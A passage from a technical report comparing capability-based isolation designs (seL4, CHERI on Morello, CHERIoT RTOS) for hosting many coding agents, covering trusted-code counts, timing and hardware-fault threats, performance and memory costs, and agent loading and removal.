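| Scheduler | picks the next thread | refuse to run threads | no |

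After boot, no part can access all of memory. The loader could, but it runs once, and the system then erases it and adds its memory to the heap. The switcher, at about 355 assembly instructions, is the most privileged part left. When one compartment calls another, it does the following:

1. The caller passes the switcher a sealed capability that identifies the function it wants. Only the switcher can unseal it.
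2. The switcher records where to return to on a stack that no compartment can reach.
3. It clears every register that doesn't hold an argument, cuts the stack capability down to the unused part and fills that part with zeros.
4. It jumps to the function. On the way back, it clears the stack and registers again before restoring the caller's.

A mistake in the third step could leave one of B's capabilities where A's code can access it, so the switcher must still be trusted. The scheduler can deny B processor time, but it can't read B's registers because it receives only sealed references to threads' saved state.

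Amar and colleagues assume that an attacker can run any instructions inside a compartment, so nobody outside an untrusted compartment has to trust the compiler that built it, though they do have to trust the one that built the allocator. They also assume that the four parts have no bugs and that the processor has no bugs or side channels. Formal verification of the hardware and software is under way.

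CHERIoT RTOS couldn't host the agents themselves. It fixes its compartments and threads at build time, and no coding agent would fit in its memory. It might suit a separate chip beside the main processor that holds signing keys or approves payments, where a short list of trusted components matters more than flexibility.

### The count for four systems

The table applies the procedure to A and B. The hybrid column assumes a version of seL4 running on a CHERI processor, with agents and servers compiled as pure-capability code. "To count" marks a figure that the operator should get from the source code of the exact version being offered.

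| Component | seL4, 64-bit Arm | CheriBSD on Morello | CHERIoT RTOS | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | assumed correct | architecture proved, chip assumed correct | architecture builds on CHERI proofs, verification of the core under way | chip assumed correct |
| Firmware and boot code | to count, assumed correct | to count | loader to count, runs once | to count |
| Compiler | trusted for kernel and servers | trusted for kernel, servers and pointer bounds | trusted for the core parts | trusted for kernel, servers and pointer bounds |
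| Kernel | 10,000–12,000 lines, proved on one core | to count, no correctness proof | switcher, about 355 instructions | to count, no verified CHERI build |
| Launcher | to count | to count | none, fixed when built | to count |
| Allocator | none in the kernel; the launcher divides memory | in the kernel, to count | shared heap, to count | as seL4 |
| Drivers and IOMMU | one Ethernet driver has 569 lines; IOMMU unproved | in the kernel, to count | to count | as seL4 |
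| Tool servers | to count | to count | to count | to count |

Any count that fills the gaps should cover only the code that ends up in the build, because a source tree contains drivers and options for many machines. This is easy for seL4, since building a verified configuration produces a single file, kernel_all_pp.c, which contains the kernel source on which the proofs are based. For CheriBSD, the nearest equivalent is the set of files that the compiler reads for the chosen kernel configuration.

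The table omits a program's own allocator, which sets pointer bounds, because a bad allocator inside A can't give A access to any memory the kernel hasn't already mapped for it. A bad allocator inside the file server could matter, since that server holds both agents' files, so an operator should count a server's libraries as part of the server.

Coding agents on seL4 need a Linux virtual machine for their tools. If agents A and B share one, Linux must be trusted, and seL4's proofs do little to protect B from A. If each has its own, A's copy of Linux can be completely compromised without exposing B, so neither copy has to be trusted. The program that manages each virtual machine doesn't have to be trusted either, because seL4 gives every virtual machine a separate one. Whether the agents share a virtual machine changes the count more than the choice between seL4 and a hybrid kernel does.

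CheriBSD does not similarly reduce the number of components that must be trusted if the agents are processes on the same kernel. Its processor checks make many kernel bugs harder to exploit, as the FreeBSD case showed, but the whole kernel can still read B's data and decide who else may read it. Lowering the count in the CheriBSD column would require a hypervisor underneath, which would need its own row.

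### Leaks through timing

No capability check prevents A from learning about B through timing. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, which is much faster than main memory and which A and B may share. A fills part of the cache with its own data and waits. If B then uses memory that maps to the same part of the cache, it pushes out some of A's data. When A reads its data again, the slow reads reveal which memory B touched, and that can be enough to reconstruct a key. A accesses only its own memory, so both seL4 and CHERI permit every step. An agent that can run native code, as coding agents routinely do, can mount such an attack.

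The countermeasure for seL4 is time protection. The kernel divides the larger, shared cache between security domains so that they never compete for the same part. It can't divide the small cache and other state inside the core, so it resets them on every switch between domains. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, because the length of the switch could otherwise leak information. Researchers have implemented time protection on Arm and x86 and measured its effect, and have ported it to RISC-V with hardware support.

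Agents that share memory are harder to protect. Suppose the policy lets agent A send data to agent B through a shared page but forbids anything in the other direction. Sison explains that B's reads change which parts of the page are in the cache, and A can detect this by timing its own access, so information also flows from B to A. Copying between separate pages closes the leak but is slow, and setting aside part of the cache for shared pages wastes space. Trying to push the page out of the cache by loading other data still leaks. Sison's group is now using an experimental RISC-V processor that can clear one section of the shared cache on command.

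In July 2026, the proof of time protection was still incomplete, even for seL4's abstract specification under a policy of strict isolation. The proofs for the C code and for controlled sharing come later, so an operator can't yet treat time protection as a verified feature of seL4.

CHERI has no equivalent. It may even make the problem harder to solve inside a process, because a call between compartments needn't enter the kernel, so there is no natural moment to reset the core's state. The simplest remedy, which works with every design, is to use separate machines, or at least cores that share no cache, for agents whose owners must not learn anything about each other.

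### Accelerators and other devices with direct memory access

Network cards and disk controllers can bypass the processor's page tables, and they usually bypass CHERI's checks too because they use plain addresses instead of capabilities. The IOMMU should limit which memory these devices can reach, but it is the part of an seL4 system with the weakest evidence of correctness. The verified builds leave it out, and in 2026 researchers at UNSW Sydney were still working on a clean model of how the kernel should support it. The IOMMU also protects memory only in whole pages, so if a network buffer shares a page with other data, the card can reach both.

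Accelerators matter most for agents. If the language model runs on a local graphics processor, as in most of the *AgentCgroup* runs, the text that every agent sends to the model passes through that processor's memory. An IOMMU can keep the processor out of the rest of the machine, but it can't separate A's text from B's once both are on the accelerator. The accelerator's driver, its firmware and the program that serves the model must therefore all be trusted. These components can easily be larger than the kernel, and neither a capability kernel nor a CHERI processor removes the need to trust them. If agents call a model over the network instead, the provider has to keep their text separate.

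CapChecker, a research design from Cambridge, extends hardware capabilities to accelerators. The processor gives it capabilities for the buffers that a task needs, and the CapChecker circuit, placed between the accelerator and memory, checks each access against them. It can therefore limit access by buffer instead of by page, and the accelerator doesn't have to support capabilities itself. This would suit an accelerator that runs separate tasks on separate buffers. A model server that combines requests from many agents into one batch gives a single task access to all of those requests, so the server itself has to keep them apart.

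### Induced hardware faults

Both kinds of capability are bits in a memory chip, and an attacker can sometimes change bits without writing to them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighboring rows. Heiser lists Rowhammer, radiation and overclocking among the cases in which seL4's proofs no longer apply.

On seL4, a flipped bit in a page table could make one of A's pages map to B's memory, and a flipped bit in a capability slot could make the capability refer to the wrong object. On a CHERI machine, a flipped bit in a capability's stored bounds could widen them. The processor clears the tag when software overwrites part of a capability, but a disturbance changes bits without a write, so the tag could stay set. A hybrid design is exposed to both kinds of flip, since it stores its kernel's tables and its hardware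 capabilities in the same chips.

Software can do little about induced bit flips. Error-correcting memory catches most single flips but not every combination of flips, and an operator should insist on it for any of the three designs. Induced faults threaten all three, so someone comparing the designs can otherwise leave these faults out.

### Is a smaller count safer?

Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. If trusted component *i* has *nᵢ* thousand lines and *dᵢ* bugs per thousand, the expected number of bugs in all trusted components is the sum of *nᵢ* × *dᵢ*. If *d* is the same for every component, fewer lines of trusted code always means fewer expected bugs. At the cited rate, Linux's 20 million lines would contain 20,000 to 60,000 bugs, and a 12,000-line kernel would contain 12 to 36.

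Some evidence suggests that a smaller kernel improves security even without proofs of correctness. A study by Heiser's group found that moving to a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of the known critical Linux vulnerabilities and made another 55% less than critical. The benefit came as much from moving code out of kernel mode as from having less of it. But commercial systems built on small kernels, including QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have also had critical vulnerabilities.

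The comparison changes once *d* varies. By the rule of thumb, a 500-line unverified server that keeps A's files apart from B's, about the size of the larger components in LionsOS, contains 0.5 to 1.5 bugs. By the same rule, seL4's roughly 10,000 verified lines should contain 10 to 30, yet the seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. This is the project's own account, but the code is open and anyone could publish a counterexample. On these figures, the server is more likely than the kernel to expose B's files, even though it is one-twentieth the size.

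seL4's unverified code makes the same point. The Foundation has found defects in the multicore and virtualisation code, and small ones in every class of code that the proofs take for granted. The x86 virtual-machine flaw described earlier was in a single function of an unverified build, `restore_vmx()`, and it was present in three successive major versions. Anyone who had counted only lines would have rated that build about as safe as a verified one.

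The comparison between CHERIoT RTOS's switcher and seL4 is closer. At one to three bugs per 1,000 instructions, the switcher's 355 instructions would contain 0.4 to 1.1 bugs. Amar and colleagues note that seL4 has about as many unverified instructions. seL4 also has 10,000 lines that have a proof. If the switcher fails, it can expose less, because it can't reach most of memory. Which system is safer for keeping B's data from A depends on the other components that must be trusted, especially the allocator in CHERIoT RTOS and the file server on seL4.

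Compiler testing provides independent evidence for the value of proofs. Researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found optimisation bugs in every one except CompCert, which has a correctness proof, despite testing it for about six processor-years.

Size also affects how much work a proof takes. The original proof of seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of C, and Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Dividing a component into *k* equal parts could in theory cut the work to 1/*k*, so ten 500-line servers might take a tenth of the effort of one 5,000-line server. He calls this highly optimistic because the parts need extra specification where they meet. Early trials suggest that automatic tools can verify components of that size, at least when seL4 enforces the boundaries between them.

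An operator with a limited budget should therefore rank the list by how much of B's data each unproved component could expose, and use size only to break ties. On most agent hosts, the launcher and the file server will rank highest. Splitting the file server into small copies, one for each agent's data, removes most of its code from the list without any proof, because a copy that A has taken over holds none of B's data.

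## Estimating the performance cost

Splitting servers into smaller programs adds domain crossings, and each crossing takes processor time. Pure-capability code generally runs slower even between crossings, because its pointers are wider. To compare the designs, an operator needs to know how often the agents' programs cross between domains and how much time they spend running pure-capability code.

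### The price of an seL4 call

seL4's *Performance* gives the number of processor cycles that a call and its reply take on several processors. The table uses the November 2026 figures for the standard kernel, adds the two parts together and converts the sum to time.

| Processor | Clock | Call | Reply | Round trip | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-A9, 32-bit | 1.0 GHz | 372 | 354 | 726 cycles | 726 ns |
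| Arm Cortex-A57 | 1.9 GHz | 419 | 431 | 850 cycles | 447 ns |
| Intel Haswell | 3.4 GHz | 790 | 653 | 1,443 cycles | 424 ns |
| Intel Skylake | 3.4 GHz | 741 | 597 | 1,338 cycles | 394 ns |
| SiFive U54, RISC-V | 1.5 GHz | 744 | 751 | 1,495 cycles | 997 ns |

These figures come from favourable conditions. Both programs run on the same core, the server doesn't use the floating-point unit, and the build includes the kernel's fast path. The verified x86 build lacks the fast path, so its calls should take longer. The Skylake figure also leaves out the protection against Meltdown, a processor flaw that lets a program read kernel memory. A Skylake host that runs agents' native code needs that protection.

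The MCS kernel, the variant with strict time limits, raises the A57's round trip from 850 to 885 cycles. On the RISC-V board, MCS adds only 5% to a round trip but more than triples the time for a notification (a signal that carries no message), from 1,177 to 3,994 cycles. Drivers use notifications heavily, so this increase would affect a host with a lot of network traffic more than the slightly longer round trips would. The published figures also change over time, and in 2021 the A57's round trip was 793 cycles.

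Kernel operations take longer on a multicore seL4 because each core has to take a single lock that protects the whole kernel. In a poster for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit, Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports that this lock can add around 50% to the time of critical operations. The percentage is high because the operations are so short. If the full 50% applies to a round trip, the A57's 850 cycles become 1,275. Running a separate kernel on each core, as UNSW Sydney favours, avoids the lock and keeps the single-core speed. However, it changes how the system moves threads between cores and manages memory, so existing launchers may need redesigning.

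A kernel can avoid most of the overhead of a call by keeping every program in one address space and relying on a safe programming language to separate them. *safeL4* (2026) reports that calls between domains in such a system were 7.8 to 22.3 times faster than in seL4, although the system allocated memory more slowly. The compiler must then be in the trusted computing base, and the language can't confine an agent's tools if they are written in C.

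### The price of a compartment switch

Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier (2023), in *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities*, timed compartment switches on a real Morello board. They compiled their test programs in CHERI hybrid mode, and a small trusted switcher changed the memory bounds and the stack on each call. A switch took under 400 cycles when the code and data it needed were already in the cache, and 900 to 1,000 when they weren't. More than 99.9% of the switches in the test programs took the shorter time.

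The total slowdown depended on where the compartment boundaries were. In libsodium, a cryptography library, isolating two conversion functions added 0.1% to the running time, while isolating an encryption function added 12.2%. The encryption function kept calling a small helper outside its compartment, and isolating all the functions together added less running time than isolating it alone. In the database SQLite, putting the file-system code in its own compartment slowed the program by 119.9%. The program switched compartments 2.49 times per 1,000 instructions. At 400 cycles each, those switches add about 1,000 cycles per 1,000 instructions, which accounts for most of the slowdown on a processor that completes roughly one instruction per cycle.

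*Enabling Security on the Edge* (Ferraro, Bastoni and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for a network stack on Morello, also in hybrid mode. With the application and the stack in one compartment, a write took about 125 ns longer than without CHERI, or about 310 cycles at Morello's 2.5 GHz. The extra time comes from a detour through the trusted program that manages the compartments. With the stack in its own compartment, the extra time was about 200 ns, or 500 cycles, including the time to take a lock. Ferraro and colleagues discarded about 10% of their measurements as outliers, so these figures don't describe the slowest calls.

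When two applications competed for the stack's lock, the overhead rose to about 19,000 ns. So waiting for a busy server can take far longer than reaching it, and the same would be true for agents queuing for a tool server on seL4. The compartmentalised stack kept its full network bandwidth, but this is weak evidence that compartments add little overhead, because the network card was the bottleneck in every configuration. The stack also polls the card continuously, so the work added by the compartments can't be measured from processor use.

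### The Morello measurements of 2023

The best-known figures for pure-capability code come from SPECint 2006, a standard set of processor-heavy programs. *Initial results*, from CTSRD-CHERI, the project that developed CHERI, gives the average slowdown for a series of configurations. The researchers ran them all on FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), using the same design files as the manufactured Morello chip.

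| Code | Processor design | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pure-capability code | as shipped | 28.01% |
| Benchmark ABI | as shipped | 14.97% |
| Benchmark ABI | modified to handle exceptions better | 7.40% |
| Benchmark ABI | also given larger store queues | 5.70% |
| Ordinary code with pointers padded to 128 bits | modified | 1.8–3.0%, as an estimate |

The fall from 28.01% to 14.97% comes from a change in how the software is compiled. Normally, when a program calls a function in another library, the bounds on the code it may run change as well. Morello's branch predictor predicts where the jump will land but not the new bounds, so the processor has to wait. Compiling for the Benchmark ABI removes this wait by keeping one set of bounds for the whole program and jumping to plain addresses, but it also removes part of the protection.

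The next two improvements required changes to the processor. On Morello, whether storing a capability raises an exception can depend on the data being stored, and the Arm core on which Morello is based handles this badly. Working around the problem reduced the slowdown to 7.40%. The queues that hold pending stores were still sized for 64-bit values, and enlarging them reduced the slowdown to 5.70%.

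Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023) explain in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* that Arm had only 12 months to add CHERI to the core. They warn against using measurements on Morello to predict a mature product's performance, and say that newer Arm cores probably handle the exceptions properly already. In their tests with dynamically linked programs, the last three measured figures were slightly higher, at 15.17%, 7.72% and 6.28%.

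The starting estimate for an operator using full protection on a shipped Morello board is therefore 28%. The 5.70% figure describes a modified processor that outsiders can't obtain, running code with reduced protection. The 1.8–3.0% estimate is further removed from a real product, because the code used for it contains no capabilities and only imitates their size. CTSRD-CHERI considers 2–3% achievable on an optimised processor. The argument is reasonable, since each improvement addressed a specific bottleneck, but it is a projection by CHERI's own developers.

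CTSRD-CHERI's *Caveats* adds that SPECint is a narrow workload and that the team used its smaller "train" inputs because the FPGAs were slow. With the full inputs on the manufactured chip, the overhead was lower.

### Databases and other programs on shipped boards

Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, compiled whole database systems as pure-capability code and ran them on a Morello board.

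| Database | Slowdown | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Redis | 5% | large, up to 66% across the systems tested |
| LevelDB, data in memory | 53% | large, up to 66% across the systems tested |
| LevelDB, data mostly on disk | 48% | not reported separately |
| SQLite | none they could measure | negligible |
| LadyBugDB | negligible | negligible |

The differences come mostly from how each program arranges its data. Morello loads a capability as quickly as an ordinary 64-bit number, but takes twice as long to store a pair of capabilities as a pair of numbers. The cache also holds only half as many pointers when they are capabilities. Both effects slow LevelDB down because it buffers its writes in a structure made largely of pointers. SQLite and LadyBugDB avoid these effects because they refer to most of their data by number.

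Individual data structures slowed down more than whole databases, because a database also spends time parsing queries and writing logs. Searching and updating a B+ tree, which packs many entries into each block, was 13–33% slower. Inserting into a linked list was up to 150% slower. A queue shared between threads was 858% slower in the worst case and 149% slower when more threads competed for it.

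Redis's 5% overhead may understate the slowdown under heavy load, since the test used a single client and Redis handled relatively few operations per second. The researchers also couldn't port MySQL to CHERI, and their port of DuckDB ran only simple queries. An operator therefore can't assume that a database will run on CHERI, even if the expected overhead is acceptable.

*Sweet or Sour CHERI* (Sun, Singer and Wang, 2025) tested 20 C and C++ programs on a shipped Morello, including a JavaScript engine and software that runs language models. Overheads ranged from negligible to 1.65 times the baseline, and were highest in programs that use many pointers or depend heavily on memory speed. The ratio of memory instructions to computing instructions executed was 0.31 for running a language model and 1.16 for a network simulator from a standard benchmark suite. An operator can measure this ratio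 on an ordinary Arm machine before porting any tools, to get an early idea of which ones are likely to slow down.

### Measurements on newer CHERI cores

Research on newer cores has concentrated on the slowdown from protecting freed memory, which adds to the slowdown from wider pointers. On CHERI-Toooba, a RISC-V core that researchers run on FPGAs, *PICASSO* (2026) reports an average slowdown of 11% for CheriBSD's existing method and 5% for its own. *CHERI-D* (2026) reports 13.3% for CheriBSD's method, 5.8% for PICASSO and 1.6% for its own design. Some results differ greatly from these averages, and both new designs were slower than CheriBSD's method on one of the test programs. Both require changes to the processor, so an operator can't add them to a board already in use.

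None of these figures shows how much slower pure-capability code is than ordinary code on a commercial CHERI processor. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, call CHERI's effect on performance "understudied" because researchers had no simulator that modelled a CHERI processor's internal timing. They have adapted the gem5 simulator to model it. The adapted version can boot CheriBSD and run an operator's own programs, so an operator could use it to test how sensitive a tool's performance is to cache or queue sizes. The accuracy of the results still depends on how closely the model matches the processor on sale.

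### The reference host

The reference host makes 5,000 domain crossings a second. At 850 cycles each, these crossings use 4.25 million cycles a second, or 0.17% of one 2.5 GHz core. But pure-capability code slows all the work on the 8 to 13 cores that the host's agents keep busy.

| Cost | Calculation | Share of one 2.5 GHz core |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 messages | 5,000 × 850 cycles | 0.17% |
| seL4 messages with the multicore lock | 5,000 × 1,275 cycles | 0.26% |
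| Compartment switches | 5,000 × 400 cycles | 0.08% |
| Pure-capability code, modified Morello | 5.7% of 8–13 cores | 46–74% |
| Pure-capability code, shipped Morello | 28% of 8–13 cores | 224–364% |

On this host, wider pointers use hundreds of times as much processor time as seL4's messages, even with the most favourable Morello measurement. The choice between messages and compartment switches hardly affects the total. At the more realistic rate of 150 crossings a second, messages would use about 0.005% of a core.

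The delay is also too small for a user to notice. In a tool call with 50 crossings, the crossings take about 17 microseconds in total, while many tool calls last for seconds. This estimate excludes a server's own checks, copies and disk accesses, as well as time spent waiting for other agents. If each of the 5,000 crossings waited 19 microseconds for a lock, as in the contended network stack, the waits would add up to 95 milliseconds in every second.

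The calculation mixes cycle counts from different processors, so the small differences in the table mean little. The gap between the messages and the wider pointers is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong. If a message took ten times as long as on the A57, all the messages together would still use less than 2% of a core.

### When compartments become cheaper than messages

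Components that call each other often enough can make up for the cost of pure-capability code through cheaper crossings. To find the rate at which this happens, take one fully busy core and let:

- *F* be its clock rate, in cycles per second;
- *f* be the number of crossings per second;
- *m* be the cycles for a message and its reply;
- *s* be the cycles for a compartment switch and its return;
- *p* be the slowdown from pure-capability code, as a fraction.

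Messages cost *fm* cycles a second. Compartments cost *fs* cycles a second for the switches plus about *pF* for the slower code. The two are equal when *fm* = *fs* + *pF*, which gives

*f* = *pF* / (*m* − *s*).

Messages take less processor time than compartments below this rate and more above it. If the core is busy only part of the time, *F* should be the number of cycles it spends running the code, because an agent's wide pointers take no processor time while it is idle.

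With *p* = 5.7%, *F* = 2.5 billion, *m* = 850 and *s* = 400, the upper figure from Kressel and colleagues, the break-even rate is 142.5 million divided by 450, or about 317,000 crossings a second per core. They describe a switch as including both the call and the return. If the 400 cycles covered only one direction, *s* would be 800, only 50 below *m*, and the break-even rate would rise to about 2.9 million, close to the most messages the core could handle if it did nothing else.

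| Assumption changed | Break-even rate per core |
|---|---|
| none | 317,000 a second |
| *p* = 2%, as projected for an optimised processor | 111,000 a second |
| *p* = 28%, as on a shipped Morello | 1,556,000 a second |
| *m* = 1,275, with the multicore lock | 163,000 a second |
| *s* = 200, with a faster switch | 219,000 a second |

The reference host makes roughly 400 to 600 crossings a second for each busy core, and most of these rates are hundreds of times higher. Calls between libraries can exceed even these rates. The isolated file-system code in SQLite switched compartments about once every 400 instructions, which is millions of times a second on a busy core. Sending each of those calls through seL4 would have added roughly twice as many cycles as the compartment switches did. These figures are a reason to use messages for calls to tool servers, and compartments for image decoders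 and other libraries that a program calls constantly.

The break-even rate counts all of *p* against the compartments, although pure-capability code also stops buffer overruns. An operator who wants that protection anyway accepts *p* in either case, so only *m* and *s* matter, and a compartment is faster at every rate if *s* is smaller. *p* should then be compared with the slowdown from other ways to get memory safety. Meignan--Masson and colleagues also tested Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, which labels small blocks of memory and checks that each pointer carries the matching label. It slowed Redis by 1% and LevelDB by 7%. In one of their tests, it caught 89% of the out-of-bounds accesses, while CHERI caught all of them.

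Both compartment studies used CHERI's hybrid mode, which provides compartments without most of the overhead of wider pointers. Hybrid mode keeps *p* close to zero and can make compartments faster than messages from the first call, but it does not protect against overruns inside a compartment. In pure-capability code, switching times may differ from the studies' figures because the processor has more capabilities to save and restore.

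### How much memory wider pointers use

Because agents run out of memory first, the size of pointers may matter more to an operator than their speed. If pointers fill a fraction *q* of a heap of size *H*, doubling their width adds *qH*. An agent with a 512 MB heap that is 20% pointers would therefore need about 102 MB more. Across the reference host's 100 agents, this adds about 10 GB to the original 51 GB.

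The 20% is an assumption, and the database results show how much the increase can vary. If agents' tools needed 66% more memory, as the worst of the databases did, each agent would need another 338 MB and the host another 34 GB. Memory use would also peak higher when agents run test suites. If every peak grew by 20%, the 128 GB machine in *AgentCgroup* could hold only 26 to 53 agents instead of 32 to 64.

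The formula leaves out padding. A capability has to start at an address divisible by 16, so a small record can grow by more than its pointer does. For example, a record with a 4-byte number and a pointer takes 16 bytes in ordinary 64-bit code. Half of that is the pointer, so the formula predicts 24 bytes. But the compiler has to add 12 bytes of padding before the 16-byte capability, which brings the record to 32 bytes. Programs that keep millions of such records can double in size. The tags add about 4 MB for each 512 MB agent.

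seL4's capability slots, at about 4 MB per agent or less, are small by comparison. Dividing services among many processes uses extra memory as well, since each needs its own stack, page tables and buffers, and an operator should include these in the comparison.

### What to benchmark

An operator can replace most of the assumptions above with a few measurements:

1. Record a typical day of agents' work, including busy processor time, peak memory and calls to each tool server.
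2. On one CHERI machine, run the same interpreters, compilers and test suites as ordinary code and as pure-capability code. The difference in running time gives *p*, and the difference in peak memory replaces the estimate of *qH*. The Benchmark ABI is unsuitable here because it weakens the protection.
3. On the same machine, time an empty call between two seL4 processes and an empty call between two compartments. These give *m* and *s*.
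4. Repeat the third step after other programs have filled the caches, and again while several agents call the same server.
5. Record the slowest 1% of calls as well as the average, because a few long waits can delay an agent without changing the average much.

The calculations here had to combine a message on an A57 with a switch on Morello. A cycle doesn't represent the same amount of work on both processors, so measuring *m* and *s* on the same chip could change the break-even rate considerably. This is possible because, according to the University of Cambridge, its CHERI version of seL4 runs on Morello and on a RISC-V core called CVA6-CHERI.

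Warm caches make both compartment switches and seL4 messages faster. A benchmark that repeats the same call thousands of times keeps its code and data in the cache, whereas an agent may call its mail server once an hour. Comparing a warm result with a cold one is even more misleading. A cold compartment switch takes 900 to 1,000 cycles and a seL4 message on the A57 takes 850, but the seL4 figure comes from a benchmark that repeats its calls, and a cold message would take longer.

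The size of the test input can also change the measured overhead. *BLACKOUT* (2025), which extends CHERI to protect secret data from timing leaks, found a much larger overhead for pure-capability code in a binary search than in its other tests, especially with small inputs. The overheads were also significantly lower when the programs ran without an operating system. A short test program may therefore mostly measure start-up and linking, which happen only once in agents' long-running tools.

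Comparisons between whole systems can hide which part made the difference. On the same board, SQLite with an isolated file system on Kressel and colleagues' small operating system ran 1.4 times as fast as ordinary SQLite on Debian Linux. The isolation itself more than doubled the running time, so much of the gain presumably came from avoiding Linux's system calls. In one of Meignan--Masson and colleagues' tests, Redis handled about 22,000 operations a second with CHERI and 16,000 with memory tagging, but the tagging tests ran on a different processor, where Redis handled only about 16,000 even without protection.

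## Loading, updating and removing agents at run time

The reference host loads ten agents and removes ten every minute, or 14,400 of each a day, so small errors add up. A file server that fails to free 100 KB after each removal, for example, leaks about 1.4 GB a day.

Loading works much the same way with hardware and software capabilities. Removal differs more, because seL4's kernel keeps a record of every capability and a CHERI processor keeps none.

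### An agent's life as a seL4 process

Take the small agent described earlier, which may read the project files and mail the accountant, and give it 512 MB. It goes through eight steps:

1. **Check the package.** A checker verifies the package's signature and compares the permissions it requests with the operator's policy. The checker is the trusted component, and the likeliest failure is a bug in its parsing code. The parser should therefore run in its own process, with access to nothing but the package. A valid signature shows who published the package, but not whether it is harmful.
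2. **Allocate memory.** The launcher retypes a free 512 MB region into a thread, a CNode, page tables and frames. The kernel won't reuse memory that still contains objects, so a careless launcher can't give two agents the same page this way. The launcher's likely failure is fragmentation, where 512 MB is free but only in small pieces.
3. **Load and link the code.** A trusted loader maps the frames into its own address space, copies the program in and fills in the addresses of library functions. It then maps the code for the agent as executable but not writable. If the loader forgets to remove its own mapping, anyone who takes over the loader later can change the agent's code.
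4. **Grant capabilities.** The tool servers create records of the agent's permissions, and the launcher mints endpoint capabilities with matching badges. Both are trusted. If a badge number still has a departed agent's record attached, the new agent gets the old one's permissions.
5. **Start the agent.** The launcher sets the thread's priority, chooses an endpoint to receive reports of its faults, and starts it. If the launcher sets the priority too high, the agent can keep others off the processor. Without the fault endpoint, a crashed agent just stops, and the launcher receives no report.
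6. **Add a newly written tool.** The agent sends the tool to a process server, which takes it through the first five steps with a subset of the agent's permissions. The process server is trusted. If it starts the tool with its own permissions, it repeats the Tymshare compiler's mistake.
7. **Withdraw a permission.** The launcher revokes the badged capability, and the tool server deletes its record. The kernel and the server are trusted. A request that the server has already accepted can still take effect.
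8. **Stop the agent and reuse its memory.** The launcher suspends the thread, revokes the agent's badges and then revokes the untyped region, which destroys everything made from it. The kernel and the launcher are trusted. Anything outside the region survives, such as a buffer that a server set aside for this agent. If another agent shared one of the destroyed pages, it loses the page and may crash.

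To update an agent, the launcher can load the new version beside the old one, give it its own badges, and remove the old version once the new one works. The host needs enough memory for both during the changeover. The agent's conversation and unfinished work should pass to the new version in a file or a message, because a copy of the old version's memory would contain addresses that are wrong for the new code.

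### Why Microkit suits embedded devices better

Microkit and LionsOS both build a system from a fixed description of its components and connections. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues designed LionsOS for embedded systems where safety or security is critical (*Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, 2025).

A fixed set of components is an advantage in a flight controller. Engineers know every component in advance and can check which capabilities each one holds before takeoff. The system also needs no launcher that can create and destroy programs, which removes one of the most sensitive parts of the trusted computing base.

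CHERIoT RTOS, which uses hardware capabilities, also fixes its compartments and threads at build time. Amar and colleagues chose this design so that the linker can produce a report of the system's structure, which an auditor can check automatically against a policy. According to CHERIoT's documentation, programmers mark each compartment's entry points in the source code.

On the agent host, a fixed description would require a rebuild and a restart every six seconds. Better tools for writing descriptions don't change this. For example, Acacia, which is in the seL4 Foundation's summit programme, generates Microkit descriptions from reusable modules, but it also runs at build time. Embedded devices need updates too, but only occasionally, and their set of components stays much the same. In the same programme, Philipp Scholl of ABB describes a way to update the less critical software on an industrial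 controller without disturbing its certified functions.

### Carrels

A fixed description could instead include a number of empty places for programs that arrive later. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, began work on such a platform in April 2025 with funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Trustworthy Systems' *Carrels* describes the design:

1. The operator configures a fixed number of proto-containers, which are isolated places with no program in them.
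2. To start a program, Carrels loads an executable file into a proto-container. The file includes a library that provides networking and storage, and a list of signed capabilities for the outside services it may use.
3. When the program ends, the container becomes a proto-container again.

Programs can be written in C, Rust or the part of Python that MicroPython supports. Software that needs more compatibility can run in a virtual machine with a stripped-down Linux, but Linux's boot time limits how quickly the virtual machine can start.

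These "signed capabilities" are entries in a file, unlike the tokens seL4 keeps in kernel memory. Carrels presumably checks the signatures and then grants matching seL4 capabilities. This scheme would suit packages a publisher prepares in advance. A tool that an agent has just written has no signature, so the host would need a trusted service to sign it and limit it to permissions the agent already has.

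The project aims to start and stop programs at least as fast as Linux containers. Zhu (2026) presented preliminary results at the seL4 summit on 3 September, and writes in the abstract that Carrels supports these workloads with low overhead, but gives no figures there. Trustworthy Systems' *Publications related to Operating Systems* lists the talk but no paper, so an operator can't yet compare Carrels with Linux containers.

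Even a very fast start might not help coding agents much. In *AgentCgroup*, preparing large container images took most of the start-up time, and an agent that needs the same compilers and packages on Carrels would still have to load them. Coding agents would probably also need the Linux option to run those tools. Carrels looks more promising for tool servers and small generated programs, though the number of proto-containers limits how many can run at once.

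### Managing memory outside the kernel

seL4 leaves memory allocation to user-level programs, so a badly designed memory manager can make loading slow. Each time a program requests memory, it might have to wait while the manager retypes memory, maps pages and updates its records.

In another talk, Zhu (2026) proposed keeping the path for ordinary requests short and doing the capability operations in advance or in the background. He implemented this in a library operating system for seL4 and compared it with simpler designs. He concludes that efficient dynamic allocation is practical on seL4 if the manager accounts for the overhead of capability operations. The abstract again has no figures.

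*Cichlid* (2019) took the same general approach earlier, extending a memory system based on seL4's to let applications safely build their own page tables and choose large pages. An agent launcher could use both ideas by keeping a few 512 MB regions ready, with their frames created and memory cleared, and preparing replacements while the host is lightly loaded.

Short-lived tools need this more than agents do. If the 58 processes that start each second on the reference host ran directly on seL4, with 10 MB each in 4 KB pages, they would need about 148,000 page capabilities a second, more than a 512 MB agent needs in total. At an assumed 1,000 cycles per capability, deletion alone would use 6% of a 2.5 GHz core. A manager could avoid most of this work by clearing a finished tool's frames and giving them to the next tool.

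### An agent's life as a CHERI compartment

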